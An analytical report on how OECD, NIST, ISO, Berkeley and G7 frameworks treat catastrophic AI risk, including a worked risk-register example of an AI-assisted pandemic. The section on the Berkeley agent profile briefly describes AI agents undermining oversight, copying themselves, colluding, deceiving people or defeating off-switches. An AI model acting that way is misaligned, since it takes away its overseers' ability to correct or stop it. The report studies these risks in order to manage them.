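The environment chapter of the OECD Guidelines includes a precautionary rule that companies should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This addresses the main difficulty with unprecedented risks, which is that a company can always ask for more evidence. The 2011 wording, as it appears in OECD Watch's *Chapter VI Paragraph 4*, applied to threats of serious environmental damage, and the current edition also covers irreversible damage. The campaign group Market Forces used the rule in a complaint against three large Japanese banks, so financiers as well as polluters may have to answer complaints under it.

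Some AI catastrophes would fall under the clause because they would threaten serious damage to the environment. For example, an attacker might use a model to design a disease of crops or livestock, or to sabotage a chemical plant beside a river. A developer could not put off sensible safeguards just because no such attack had happened before.

The clause is harder to apply to a disease that affects only humans, because it requires a threat to the environment. A sceptical official seems unlikely to accept that people are part of the environment, or that the disease threatens it because a collapsing society would stop maintaining its dams and reactors. The 2023 commentary, which OECD Watch reproduces, says the chapter broadly reflects the Rio Declaration, the UN's 1992 statement on environment and development. This suggests that the clause was not written with attacks on people in mind.

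Even where the clause applies, it only requires cost-effective measures. These can include expensive ones, since delaying a product for six months could be cost-effective if it prevented millions of deaths. But to show this, a complainant would need some estimate of how much the delay reduced the risk, and the lack of such estimates is the reason for having a precautionary rule.

The OECD does not repeat the clause in its AI guidance. An equivalent for threats to human life would have been a modest addition. It would have prevented companies from treating missing data as a reason to wait, without specifying how much risk they should accept.

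### The limits of remedy

Remedy is due diligence's clearest addition to the AI frameworks, but it is the least useful step after a catastrophe. The OECD lists five forms of remedy: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition.

Restitution cannot help the dead, and although compensation can help their families, the company may not have enough money. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion contributed to an epidemic that killed ten million people. If it sold everything at full value, it could pay $50,000 for each death and would have nothing left for the survivors. But its value would collapse as soon as its role became known. The OECD does not ask developers to hold insurance or reserves against such claims, and few insurers could cover them.

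When judging whether a harm is irremediable, the United Nations counts financial compensation only to the extent that it can restore the victims to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. A company therefore cannot make a fatal risk remediable by promising to compensate the victims.

The other forms of remedy would do some good. Rehabilitation could help survivors with lasting injuries, if there were enough doctors. Satisfaction includes apologies, commemorations and prison sentences for those responsible, which might matter to survivors even if they seemed small compared with the loss. A guarantee of non-repetition could involve shutting the system down, which would be valuable if the developer ran the only copies, but the developer could not recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

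Remedy also deters harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But the deterrent stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

Remedy still suits ordinary harms, and even after a disaster there are usually survivors whom a company can help. But for catastrophic harms, companies must rely almost entirely on prevention. Because a harm that can't be remedied counts as more severe, a company should put more effort into the earlier steps when remedy, the last step, would fail. The OECD could have said this explicitly, but it left companies to infer it from a definition and an example about a chatbot.

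### The case for leaving catastrophe to other texts

The OECD has a good defence against much of this criticism. Like ISO and IEC, it wrote for a wide range of companies, most of which will never have to decide whether a model could start an epidemic. It tells companies to use the guidance with other frameworks, especially more detailed ones on particular risks. *Responsible AI guidance compass for businesses*, an earlier post on the OECD's AI website, describes how the growing number of frameworks has complicated matters for companies. A new set of rules on catastrophe would have added to that complexity. Specialised texts are also easier to update as models improve.

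The OECD also gave little detail on other risks, as OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* complains. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC, the unions' advisory body at the OECD, calls the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information" and says it makes no reference to the many risks that AI poses to workers. That last complaint goes too far, since the OECD's examples include data labellers who suffer psychological harm and software that helps an employer find union organisers. Still, the criticism makes it harder to claim that the OECD neglected catastrophic risks in particular.

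The defence works well for thresholds and test methods, which a frontier developer can find elsewhere.

The argument that the OECD guidance can leave subjects to other texts works less well for its sentence on halting. A guide can do this only if readers can find the subject in those texts. The OECD's mapping table for preventing and mitigating harm does not lead to NIST's stopping clause, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no stopping rule at all. The EU duties go further, but only for the companies they cover. The OECD also included its own sentence on halting, so it did not leave the subject to others. A developer that reads this sentence has no reason to suspect that NIST has a broader one. Adding NIST's third trigger would have taken four words and burdened no retailer.

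### The five tests applied to the OECD guidance

The OECD guidance has no category or threshold for catastrophic risk. The closest category is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which the OECD defines by the type of danger rather than the size of the harm.

A company that reads only the 2026 guidance can rank an extremely severe risk low because it is unlikely. The 2018 manual and the UN principles make this harder to justify for human rights risks, including loss of life, but the company has to know about them.

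The OECD guidance includes a condition for halting both development and deployment. The condition covers imminent harm as well as harm already under way. It does not cover a catastrophe that is possible but not imminent, which is the usual case. For catastrophic risk, the guidance therefore fails this test, which NIST's framework passes, at least on paper.

The OECD does slightly better on methods for events that have never happened. It recommends red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and mentions threat modelling and risk foresight exercises. It does not explain how to carry them out or what a company should conclude from the results.

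Each company sets its own risk tolerance. The OECD expects companies to publish how they rank risks and to discuss the ranking with the people affected, which would let outsiders criticise it. But companies may take commercial confidentiality into account, and they generally do not have to disclose information that could endanger their competitive position. A developer could argue that this exception covers the results of its most worrying tests. It might also have a legitimate security reason to keep them private, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a virus could help an attacker.

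## A worked example: one catastrophic scenario in a company risk register

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has two entries in its risk register. One is a leak of customers' conversations with its chatbot, which has a 50% chance in any year and would cost the company $200 million in fines and lost business. The other is a pandemic that an attacker starts with help from the company's model, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance in any year and would kill a million people. All figures for this developer are illustrative, and nobody knows the real probability of such a pandemic.

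Which risk the developer addresses first depends on how it ranks the risks, and two common methods put the leak first.

### The two risks on a matrix

Many companies rank risks with a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. This developer scores each from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores, using these illustrative scales:

| Score | Likelihood in a year | Loss to the company |
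|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below $100 million |
| 2 | From 1 in 1,000 | From $100 million |
| 3 | From 1 in 100 | From $1 billion |
| 4 | From 1 in 10 | From $10 billion |
| 5 | From 4 in 10 | From $100 billion |

The leak gets 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which multiply to a score of 10. The pandemic gets 5 for severity because it would ruin the company, but only 1 for likelihood, so its score is 5. A weekly nuisance, such as support staff emailing the wrong customer, would also score 5, with 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity.

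The score would be the same if the pandemic killed a billion people, because the severity scale stops at 5. It would also be the same whether the likelihood were 1 in a million or just below 1 in 1,000.

Official guidance contains similar matrices. In an example from NIST's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2023), a company multiplies likelihood by impact, then rates anything above 0.20 as high and anything between 0.06 and 0.20 as moderate. If both scales run from 0 to 1, the product cannot exceed the likelihood, so a risk with a likelihood below 0.06 is always rated low, however severe its impact. NIST offers the matrix only as an illustration, but it also allows companies to set a minimum exposure for inclusion in the register, so a sufficiently unlikely catastrophe might be left out.

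### The dispute over risk matrices

Cox (2008), the best-known critic of risk matrices, observed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that people used them in areas from terrorism to highway construction, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can rank two risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard misranks two fuel leakage hazards. A matrix can even do worse than choosing at random when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as in the developer's two entries.

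Part of the problem is that the scores rank losses without showing how much they differ in size. On the developer's severity scale, a loss that scores 5 is at least a hundred times as large as one that scores 2, but the multiplication treats it as two and a half times as large.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's theorem on when a matrix agrees with a ranking by likelihood times loss. The theorem implies that no cell in the lowest likelihood column can have the top rating. That column includes risks with a likelihood of almost zero, which are small even at the worst loss on the scale, so giving any of its cells the top rating would place some tiny risks above larger ones. The pandemic's low rating is therefore not due to a careless risk manager, and a better-drawn matrix of the same kind would not give it the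 top rating either.

Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but argues that they bring some consistency, direct managers to the highest risks, and prompt discussion that can be more useful than the rating itself. Talbot also argues that critics' findings hold mainly within the scope of their studies, because studying a poorly defined matrix apart from the information people put into it does not reflect real use. Talbot compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not show how patients take the drug.

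This defence is fair for the leak, because the company can draw on past incidents. It is weaker for the pandemic, because better information would change the score only if it raised the likelihood above 1 in 1,000. The discussion could still be valuable if someone asked why a million deaths had the same score as a misdirected email.

### Expected loss to the company

The developer could measure the risks in dollars instead of scores. NIST's formula for exposure is the total loss if the event occurs, multiplied by its probability. The leak's exposure is half of $200 million, or $100 million a year. The company can't lose more than its $500 billion value in the pandemic, so the pandemic's exposure is at most one ten-thousandth of that, or $50 million a year, which still ranks it below the leak.

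Even the $50 million figure holds only if investigators trace the pandemic to the model and the company then loses everything. If the chance of tracing it were one half, the figure would fall to $25 million.

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) supports this way of thinking, noting that a moderate event every week may, over time, be a higher risk than a rare major event. That makes sense for losses a company can survive, because they average out over the years, but the pandemic would not. Over ten years, the developer has a 99.9% chance of at least one leak and about a 0.1% chance of the pandemic. A manager who prevents leaks will have results to show, while one who works on the pandemic risk will almost certainly look no more successful than one who ignored it.

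NIST also mentions that senior leaders may prefer to see the loss per occurrence instead of the loss per year. By that measure, the pandemic costs the company 2,500 times as much as the leak. Reporting both figures would take almost no extra work, and the board would at least see that one entry could end the company.

NIST is now revising its 2023 text to help companies make such comparisons. The draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (SP 800-221r1; Witte, 2026), explains how companies can combine risk registers for particular technologies into a single profile of the risks to an enterprise. NIST's announcement of 22 October lists "super intelligence", meaning AI, alongside cybersecurity and privacy among the fields whose risks companies would express in financial, mission and reputational terms. Comments are open until 7 December 2026. The draft therefore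 gives companies a way to do the integration that NIST's AI framework recommends.

For the leak, those three terms cover most of what a board needs to know. A million deaths would appear in them only indirectly, as lawsuits, a ruined reputation or a failed mission, though a developer whose stated mission is to benefit humanity could give the failed mission great weight. The 2023 text also lets analysts express consequences as human impacts, and the draft recognises several ways to quantify risk, so a company can report deaths beside dollars. But executives who want a single figure for comparing risks will probably use the dollar amount.

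### Expected loss to society

To include the victims, the developer could value each life at $10 million, again an illustrative figure. Economists base such values on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. A million deaths would be valued at $10 trillion, twenty times the company's worth. At a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is 100 deaths a year, valued at $1 billion.

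The leak should be treated the same way. If it also did customers $400 million of harm that the company never paid for, its expected cost to everyone would be $300 million a year, and the pandemic would now rank first.

However, this result depends on a probability that is little more than a guess. The table shows what happens to the pandemic entry when the guess changes (all figures illustrative):

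| Yearly probability | Matrix score | Expected loss to the company | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | $500,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | $5 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | $50 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $500 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 15 | $5 billion | $100 billion |

The leak ranks first by every measure if the pandemic's annual probability is 1 in a million, and the pandemic does if it is 1 in 100. Between those probabilities, the pandemic's expected loss to society ranges from $10 million to $100 billion a year. Two competent analysts could defend figures far apart within that range, so an executive who dislikes the ranking can change it by asking for a different estimate.

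### What the outward view cures

Under responsible business conduct, the developer must consider all one million deaths, not only those it could afford to pay for, so the company's maximum loss no longer caps the estimate. In this example, the pandemic's expected cost rises from $50 million to $1 billion.

The outward view does not add higher scores to the severity scale. If 5 is the highest score, a developer can count every death and still give the pandemic a 5, the same score as an accident that kills a few hundred people.

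Nor does it make the probability much better known, although the search for evidence that due diligence requires may narrow the range somewhat.

Each company's register also leaves out the risk from other developers. If five developers each run an independent 1 in 10,000 risk, the public faces a risk of about 1 in 2,000, yet each company can reasonably describe its own share as remote.

### Ranking by severity first

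Under the UN rule that severity must dominate for human rights, the pandemic ranks first and the leak second. The order is the same for every probability in the table, so the developer can act before settling the argument about likelihood. But if it listed a dozen scenarios that end in mass death, it would need another way to rank them.

A ranking also does not determine how much to spend. Suppose a filter for dangerous biology questions costs $20 million a year and halves the probability of the pandemic. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 without the filter, the filter saves the company an expected $25 million and society $500 million, so the company should buy it even if it considers only its own losses. For society, the filter is worth its cost at any probability above 1 in 250,000.

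Whether to delay a model is a harder decision. Suppose that postponing it costs $2 billion and removes the whole risk for a year. Based on expected loss, the delay benefits society if the probability of the pandemic is above 1 in 5,000, but it benefits the company only if the probability is above 1 in 250. Between those two figures, the delay would be good for the public and bad for shareholders. If the best estimate is 1 in 10,000 and the range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the developer should address the pandemic first under severity-first ranking, but the ranking doesn't settle whether it should pay for the delay.

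One US regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has adopted something close to classification by severity. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI, suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can start payments could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

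Likelihood is not one of those factors. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a longer list that includes whether a decision is reversible but also omits likelihood. The firm adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The OCC's scheme shows that a company can decide how strictly to control a system without first agreeing on the chance of failure. However, the scheme is not binding, and it concerns ordinary banking, such as credit decisions and fraud detection. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI.

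### The case for the ordinary register

If these problems led the developer to move the pandemic from the register to a specialist safety team, it would lose a good deal. Besides an owner and a response, each entry in NIST's 2023 template has an estimated cost for the response and a current status. A more detailed record behind the entry can hold the assumptions and the dates of the last and next assessments. If a promised filter is late, someone has to explain why. A danger outside the register has none of this unless the developer builds a second system, and the safety team's memo may never reach the meeting that sets the budget.

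The two risks also share controls. Strict limits on access make it harder for an employee to copy customers' conversations and for anyone to steal the model. Monitoring for hijacked accounts protects customers and may expose an attacker who is using someone else's login. A developer that spends money only on preventing the leak will therefore reduce the risk of the pandemic a little, but it would still need measures that do nothing for privacy, such as testing whether the model helps novices grow a virus.

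The OCC's refusal to create a separate category has a similar logic. A bank already has people who handle credit, fraud and compliance, and they may understand an AI system's effect on their area better than a new AI risk office would. The argument is less convincing for a developer with nobody who deals with epidemics.

Board attention is the least certain benefit of a register. If directors see only the ten highest-scoring entries, they may never see one that scores 5. In its 2025 guidance, NIST advises companies starting a programme not to wait for a complete register before they address "extraordinary issues", although it expects the register to become the ordinary way of communicating about risk. A company can therefore keep the pandemic in the register, provided that it does not use the entry's score to decide who hears about it.

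### Repairs to the register

The simplest fix is a severity override, a rule that sends certain entries to the board whatever their score. The developer might apply it to any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths (an illustrative figure) or use a threshold from the laws on highly capable models. It could also add severity levels above 5, each representing ten times as many deaths as the level below. NIST's 2023 text offers some support for fixed limits like the override threshold. Its sample risk-appetite statement encourages innovative solutions, but not ones that sacrifice life or safety.

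An override gives special treatment to a cell in the lowest likelihood column, which Cox's theorem rules out for a rating that tracks expected loss. This is acceptable if the override only determines who examines the risk and is not used to measure its size. The developer will also need to keep far-fetched scenarios from taking up too much of the agenda, and could do so by asking for some evidence first, such as a test in which the model helped people past a difficult step.

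The developer can make the probability easier to understand by breaking the pandemic into steps, a method called scenario analysis. NIST's 2025 guidance does this for a ransomware attack, where a 70% chance that criminals target a hospital's records and a 30% chance that they succeed give a 21% chance of loss. For the pandemic, the developer might assume a 1 in 10 chance at each of four steps: a capable group tries to use the model, it gets past the safeguards, the model's help is enough to produce the pathogen, and the release kills a million people. If each figure is the chance of that step given that the previous ones have happened, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000.

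The calculation also shows how weak the estimate is. If each step could be three times more or less likely, the result ranges from about 1 in 810,000 to 1 in 120. Small disagreements at each step therefore compound to cover almost the whole range in the earlier table. But the developer can now see which steps it can study. It can measure how much the model helps novices and hire testers to attack the safeguards, though it can do little to observe the attackers themselves. NIST recommends sensitivity analysis, which identifies the assumptions that change the result most, so that analysts can concentrate on them.

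Time spent on the pandemic entry is also likely to be most useful here. Wolters Kluwer, in an article on risk matrices, advises companies to stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and instead map how accidents could happen and check that the critical controls work. Even without an exact probability, the developer can discover that its filter fails when someone asks the question in another language.

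The register should show the uncertainty that remains. NIST notes that a range is often more useful than a single figure, and gives the example of a payroll system with a 50% to 70% chance of attack and a loss of $1.7 million to $2.4 million. NIST reports the exposure as $1.02 million to $1.44 million, using the middle estimate of 60%, so the range includes the uncertainty about the loss but not about the probability. If both varied, the range would be $850,000 to $1.68 million. The difference hardly matters for a payroll system, but fixing the pandemic's probability at 1 in 10,000 would hide most of what the board needs to know.

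NIST also suggests training people to judge their own uncertainty, which can reduce overconfidence, and holding workshops, which can challenge shared assumptions. Its suggestion to compare past forecasts with results works well for leaks. For pandemics, the developer has no past results to compare, so it can check only intermediate forecasts, such as how often testers will defeat the filter.

In a reverse stress test, the developer assumes its own ruin and asks what could have caused it, rather than asking what a particular event would cost. The developer can begin without estimating a probability, so a low score cannot remove the pandemic from the discussion. NIST's idea of risk capacity provides a starting point. Quoting an international standard, NIST suggests that this might be the largest loss a company could bear without declaring bankruptcy.

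But if the exercise starts from bankruptcy, staff can answer with a lost lawsuit instead of a pandemic. The developer should therefore repeat it, starting from a million deaths that investigators have traced to its model. Staff then work backwards through the safeguards that must have failed and the warnings that someone must have missed. They may not imagine the path a real attacker would take, but outside specialists can help with that.

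None of these repairs prevents the developer from examining the risk and then accepting it. NIST's 2025 cybersecurity guidance requires a company to avoid an unacceptable risk, perhaps by redesigning the system, if it cannot treat the risk adequately and cost-effectively. But the guidance also allows managers to revisit the company's tolerance when a risk exceeds it. This is reasonable for an ordinary software fault, because the original limit may have been too strict. For the pandemic, the developer could require the full board to approve any change to the tolerance and to record its reasons before it sees the launch forecast.

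## The Berkeley profile: adding catastrophic risk to NIST and ISO

Several fixes to the risk register resemble advice that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began writing while NIST was still drafting its framework. They first drafted passages on catastrophic risk for NIST to adopt. Later they wrote their own supplement, a profile for developers of the most capable models.

### The 2022 proposals

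NIST indicated in 2021 that it was open to covering catastrophic risk, but that someone would have to turn the principles into steps companies could follow. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, assumed that NIST lacked the resources to do this in depth, so they did it themselves. They kept each piece of guidance small so that NIST could accept some and reject others, and designed the pieces to fit into enterprise risk management.

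Unlikely disasters tend to drop out of a risk register early. To counter this, the Berkeley profile advises companies assessing risks to look for scenarios with grave consequences for society, not only the most likely ones. It also advises keeping a scenario on the register even if nobody can yet measure its probability or size.

They also suggested a five-level impact scale, adapted from an older NIST guide to information security risk. An event rates "high" if it could have a severe or catastrophic effect, such as loss of life, and "very high" if it could have several such effects. The Berkeley researchers added factors that could lead to a society-wide disaster, such as related failures in many critical services at once. But the top level, much like that of the matrix in the worked example, covers harms of very different sizes. A pandemic and an accident that kills a handful of people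 could both rate "very high". A major financial loss is enough for "high". Companies may instead use numerical estimates, which would separate these cases.

Under the profile, the company should list the ways someone could misuse its system, by accident or on purpose, at every major stage from planning to retirement, and revisit the list at least once a year. The profile's definition of an adversary includes outside attackers, so a company could not leave out terrorists on the grounds that they are not intended users, as it arguably could under the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005.

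Barrett and colleagues also wanted companies to report risk factors, including those for catastrophe, to users, incident databases and other stakeholders. They wanted people inside and outside the company to have a protected way to report misuse or vulnerabilities.

The paper's February 2023 revision, which came a month after NIST published its framework, notes which NIST subcategories each proposal could support. The advice on misuse fits under Map 1.1, the impact scale under Map 5.1, and the advice on risks that nobody can measure under Measure 3.2. The proposals are therefore compatible with NIST's final text, but that text does not include their specific instructions. The paper observes that NIST treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance. NIST had many other contributors, so it is unclear how much the paper's authors influenced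 even the general wording.

### The profile for general-purpose AI

The 2022 paper also recommended that NIST write a profile for general-purpose AI. The Berkeley researchers published one themselves in 2023. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is version 1.1 of that profile. In the post *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes this version as the first annual update, but there is no clear sign of a second.

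The profile is for any developer of a large, state-of-the-art model, whether the developer sells access to it, publishes its weights or uses it only internally. The profile therefore covers the research division that a company could leave out of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The Berkeley profile has a table for each of NIST's four functions. For most subcategories, the tables give instructions for developers of general-purpose models and reprint the most useful advice from NIST's *Playbook* and Generative AI Profile. A companion document maps the instructions to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, and to the EU's AI Act. A developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could also adopt the instructions as its risk criteria, and its audits would then cover them.

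Nine steps have the highest priority, and the authors regard them as the minimum:

| Step | NIST subcategory |
|---|---|
| Review all the steps below before each major decision to proceed | Manage 1.1 |
| Take on the risk work that the company is best placed to do | Govern 2.1 |
| Set thresholds for unacceptable risk | Map 1.5 |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses | Map 1.1 |
| Identify whether the model could have significant, severe or catastrophic impacts | Map 5.1 |
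| Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities | Measure 1.1 |
| Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 |
| Apply controls throughout the model's life | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Report risk factors inside and outside the company | Govern 4.2 |

### From NIST's wording to an instruction

Map 5.1 shows how much the Berkeley profile adds. In NIST's version, a company documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified. The company with the laboratory assistant could satisfy this by writing only "epidemic: very severe, remote."

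Barrett and colleagues tell developers to consider magnitude as well as likelihood when they set priorities, particularly where the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. Developers then work through a list of factors that can lead to such harm. These include help with weapons, related failures across critical infrastructure, the ability to deceive people, and loss of control over the system, a factor NIST left out of its Generative AI Profile. The more of these factors are present, the greater the impact is likely to be, especially if they can interact.

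Next, the company rates the impact, using the 2022 scale or an equivalent. The Berkeley profile suggests that the company also consider estimating deaths or lost years of healthy life, because such figures can show that one scenario is orders of magnitude worse than another. This would solve the problem of the ceiling. However, the profile does not yet provide a way to turn the list of factors into a score, so two developers could still rate the same model differently.

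### Thresholds and halting

Under Map 1.5, NIST asks a company only to determine and document its risk tolerance. The Berkeley profile asks the company to set thresholds that rule out any "substantial probability" of a catastrophic outcome that it has not adequately mitigated. The thresholds can be numbers, descriptions or both, and should reflect widely shared views of what is unacceptable, not just the company's own appetite for risk. For models that may have unknown abilities, the profile suggests a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, as engineers use in other fields.

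The word "substantial" makes likelihood a condition again. A developer that puts the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 10,000 a year could argue that this is not a substantial probability, even with a million lives at stake. NIST's phrase "catastrophic risks are present" contains no such condition. A developer can avoid the argument by basing its threshold on what the model can do. The profile's example is partly based on capability. In it, a company would not develop or deploy an AI agent that is capable of serious harm and has a substantial chance of departing from human intentions in ways nobody can reliably prevent or detect.

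The Berkeley profile also makes NIST's stopping clause easier to find by quoting it in the list of priorities and again in the tables, under Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1. A company's executives still decide whether the clause applies.

Some of the Berkeley profile's other advice makes halting more practical. Developers should increase the computing power used to train frontier models in small steps, for example no more than threefold at a time, and test after each step. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take five steps, so the developer would have four chances to stop before the last one. The profile also suggests emergency shutdown procedures. A developer might train its models in particular data centres and keep a direct line to their operators, who could cut the power at its request.

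None of this works once the weights are public. The Berkeley profile therefore recommends that a company planning to publish a frontier model's weights first offer restricted access, and release the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial risks or harms emerging.

### Trials on real models

In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) describe a trial of the first version on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated how far each model met each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they found too little information. They presented the results mainly to illustrate what the steps mean for real systems.

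The trial used only public information and applied the profile after the developers had finished their models. It could therefore have missed steps that a company took but did not publish, or counted published policies that its staff ignored. The trial also could not show whether following the profile would have changed a decision to release a model. Version 1.1 repeated the exercise with newer models.

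One case in version 1.1 shows how little an outsider may know about a release. xAI offered its model Grok-1 in stages before publishing the weights, which looks like what the profile recommends. But the authors did not know what safety tests xAI had run before the final stage, so they could not tell whether xAI had met the purpose of a staged release.

### The profile for AI agents

In February 2026 five of the same authors and a new colleague, Charlotte Yuan, published a separate profile for AI agents, systems that pursue goals with some independence. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports their view that approaches designed around a single model cannot adequately address the risks agents pose.

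Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) argues that the profile does not go far enough. It credits the profile with identifying real risks, including agents that undermine oversight, copy themselves or collude, but objects that the proposed controls assume that the problem they are meant to address is absent. An off-switch, for instance, is of little use against an agent that can interfere with it. The paper also objects that the profile still rests on an architecture built for single models.

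This objection is serious for loss of control but matters less for the laboratory assistant, where the danger is a human attacker and the company can still withdraw the product. The Berkeley researchers had seen part of the problem. They noted in version 1.1 that advanced systems might circumvent an off-switch and that preventing this could take special methods.

### Adoption and doubts

More than 100 people gave feedback on the first general-purpose profile, and contributors included organisations that develop large models, but commenting on a draft does not commit anyone to using it. Similar practices at a developer are not proof of adoption either, because many of the profile's ideas came from OpenAI, DeepMind and others. Openlayer's *Agentic AI Risk* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, recommends the profile for agents to companies as a starting point, along with guidance from two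 US security agencies. This suggests that people who sell AI governance know the profile, but it is little evidence about frontier developers.

The profile's most obvious weakness is that it is voluntary, and Barrett and colleagues agree. Their 2023 article argued that the leadership upheaval at OpenAI that November showed how fragile voluntary commitments are. They called for mandatory standards for foundation model developers and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. They see the profile as one small part of such a system.

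Following the profile also takes a lot of work. As a guide, it cites Anthropic's estimate that experts must spend more than 100 hours red teaming a single field, such as biology. Staged releases and small increases in training also take time, which a competitor might use to get ahead. The authors reply that most of the burden falls on a few large developers, and that companies building on someone else's model would have little to do. They also hope that shared norms will let developers compete without neglecting safety. That depends on most developers following the norms, which is another argument for making the standards mandatory.

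A harder problem is that much of the profile relies on developers' own estimates. The profile recommends outside red teams and independent audits, and warns that superficial ones can create false assurance. Within the company, it suggests separating the research team, the risk managers and the internal auditors, with the last two reporting to the board. These measures make it harder for an enthusiastic product team to choose a probability that suits it, but they help less if the whole company wants to release the model. The profile also acknowledges that best practice is still young and that its guidance rests partly on its authors' judgement.

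### Elements of responsible business conduct

The profile follows NIST's functions rather than the six steps of due diligence, but it has a fair amount in common with RBC. It includes questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the human rights section of the 2022 paper draws heavily on the UN Guiding Principles. Under the profile, developers should consult affected communities, including data labellers and artists whose work is in the training data.

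The Berkeley profile treats business relationships mainly as a way to divide risk work. Each company should do the work it has the best information or abilities for, so the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities and its customers assess their own applications. The OECD instead considers how each company is involved in the harm. The Berkeley rule is easier to apply before anything goes wrong, but it does not determine what each company owes the victims afterwards.

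The Berkeley profile gives less attention to remedy. It recommends complaint channels and redress for people a system has harmed, but it lacks the OECD's detail on the forms of remedy and on when a company owes it. This omission matters less for a catastrophe than for ordinary harms.

### The five tests applied to the Berkeley profile

Version 1.1 of the profile lists catastrophic impact as a category, along with factors that can lead to it. It leaves the threshold to each developer and gives no number of deaths or amount of damage.

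Under the Berkeley profile, low likelihood can still offset extreme severity, though less easily than in NIST's framework. A developer must consider magnitude and may not ignore a risk just because it is hard to assess. But the developer sets priorities by combining impact with likelihood, and can use the phrase "substantial probability" to dismiss an unlikely catastrophe.

The profile takes a stopping rule from NIST and strengthens it by advising developers to set thresholds. A developer that follows this advice will have written down its limits before it makes a major decision, so its safety team can cite them.

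The profile is much stronger than the NIST, ISO/IEC and OECD texts on methods for handling events that have never happened. It covers red teaming, gradual increases in training and estimates of deaths, and it points to specific tests and research on expert judgement. It also advises developers to use a risk register or similar record to list risks they cannot measure, including the possibility that a model only appears to share its developer's aims.

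The Berkeley profile gives outsiders a larger role than NIST's framework does, since its recommended controls include independent testing and auditing. The developer still chooses the testers and decides whether their findings cross its threshold.

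## Rules written for the most capable models in the G7, the EU and California

The Berkeley researchers called for mandatory standards because they doubted that companies would follow voluntary ones. The G7 countries issued a voluntary code for advanced AI in 2023, and the EU and California have since imposed legal duties on developers of the most capable models. These texts are narrower than the NIST, ISO/IEC and OECD documents. They apply to few companies, and severe risks are among the main reasons they were written.

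### The Hiroshima code

The G7's October 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for organisations that build the most advanced systems. The first is to test them at several points, particularly before release, and to "devote attention" to seven kinds of risk "as appropriate".

Several of the seven risks in the G7 code could be catastrophic, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The seventh risk is a chain reaction whose damage could extend to a whole city, community or field of activity. It is the only one the code describes by the extent of the damage, and a pandemic's damage would extend further. The code also lists bias, privacy violations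 and disinformation, and it does not rank the seven risks.

The code also says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", which is close to a prohibition. Unlike the OECD's sentence on halting, this applies even when harm is neither under way nor imminent. But the G7 does not define "substantial", or the "unreasonable risks" that testing is supposed to prevent, so each company has to interpret both.

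The G7 also asks companies, in a single sentence, to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines. It covered severe AI risks and responsible business conduct in one document more than two years before the OECD guidance, but left companies to work out how to combine them.

The OECD runs a scheme, launched in February 2025, in which organisations report how their practices compare with the code. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed submissions from 20 organisations. The participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Fujitsu, along with advisory, research and educational institutions, according to an OECD announcement (2025). According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing systemic and society-wide risks, while smaller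 ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information directly in client contracts.

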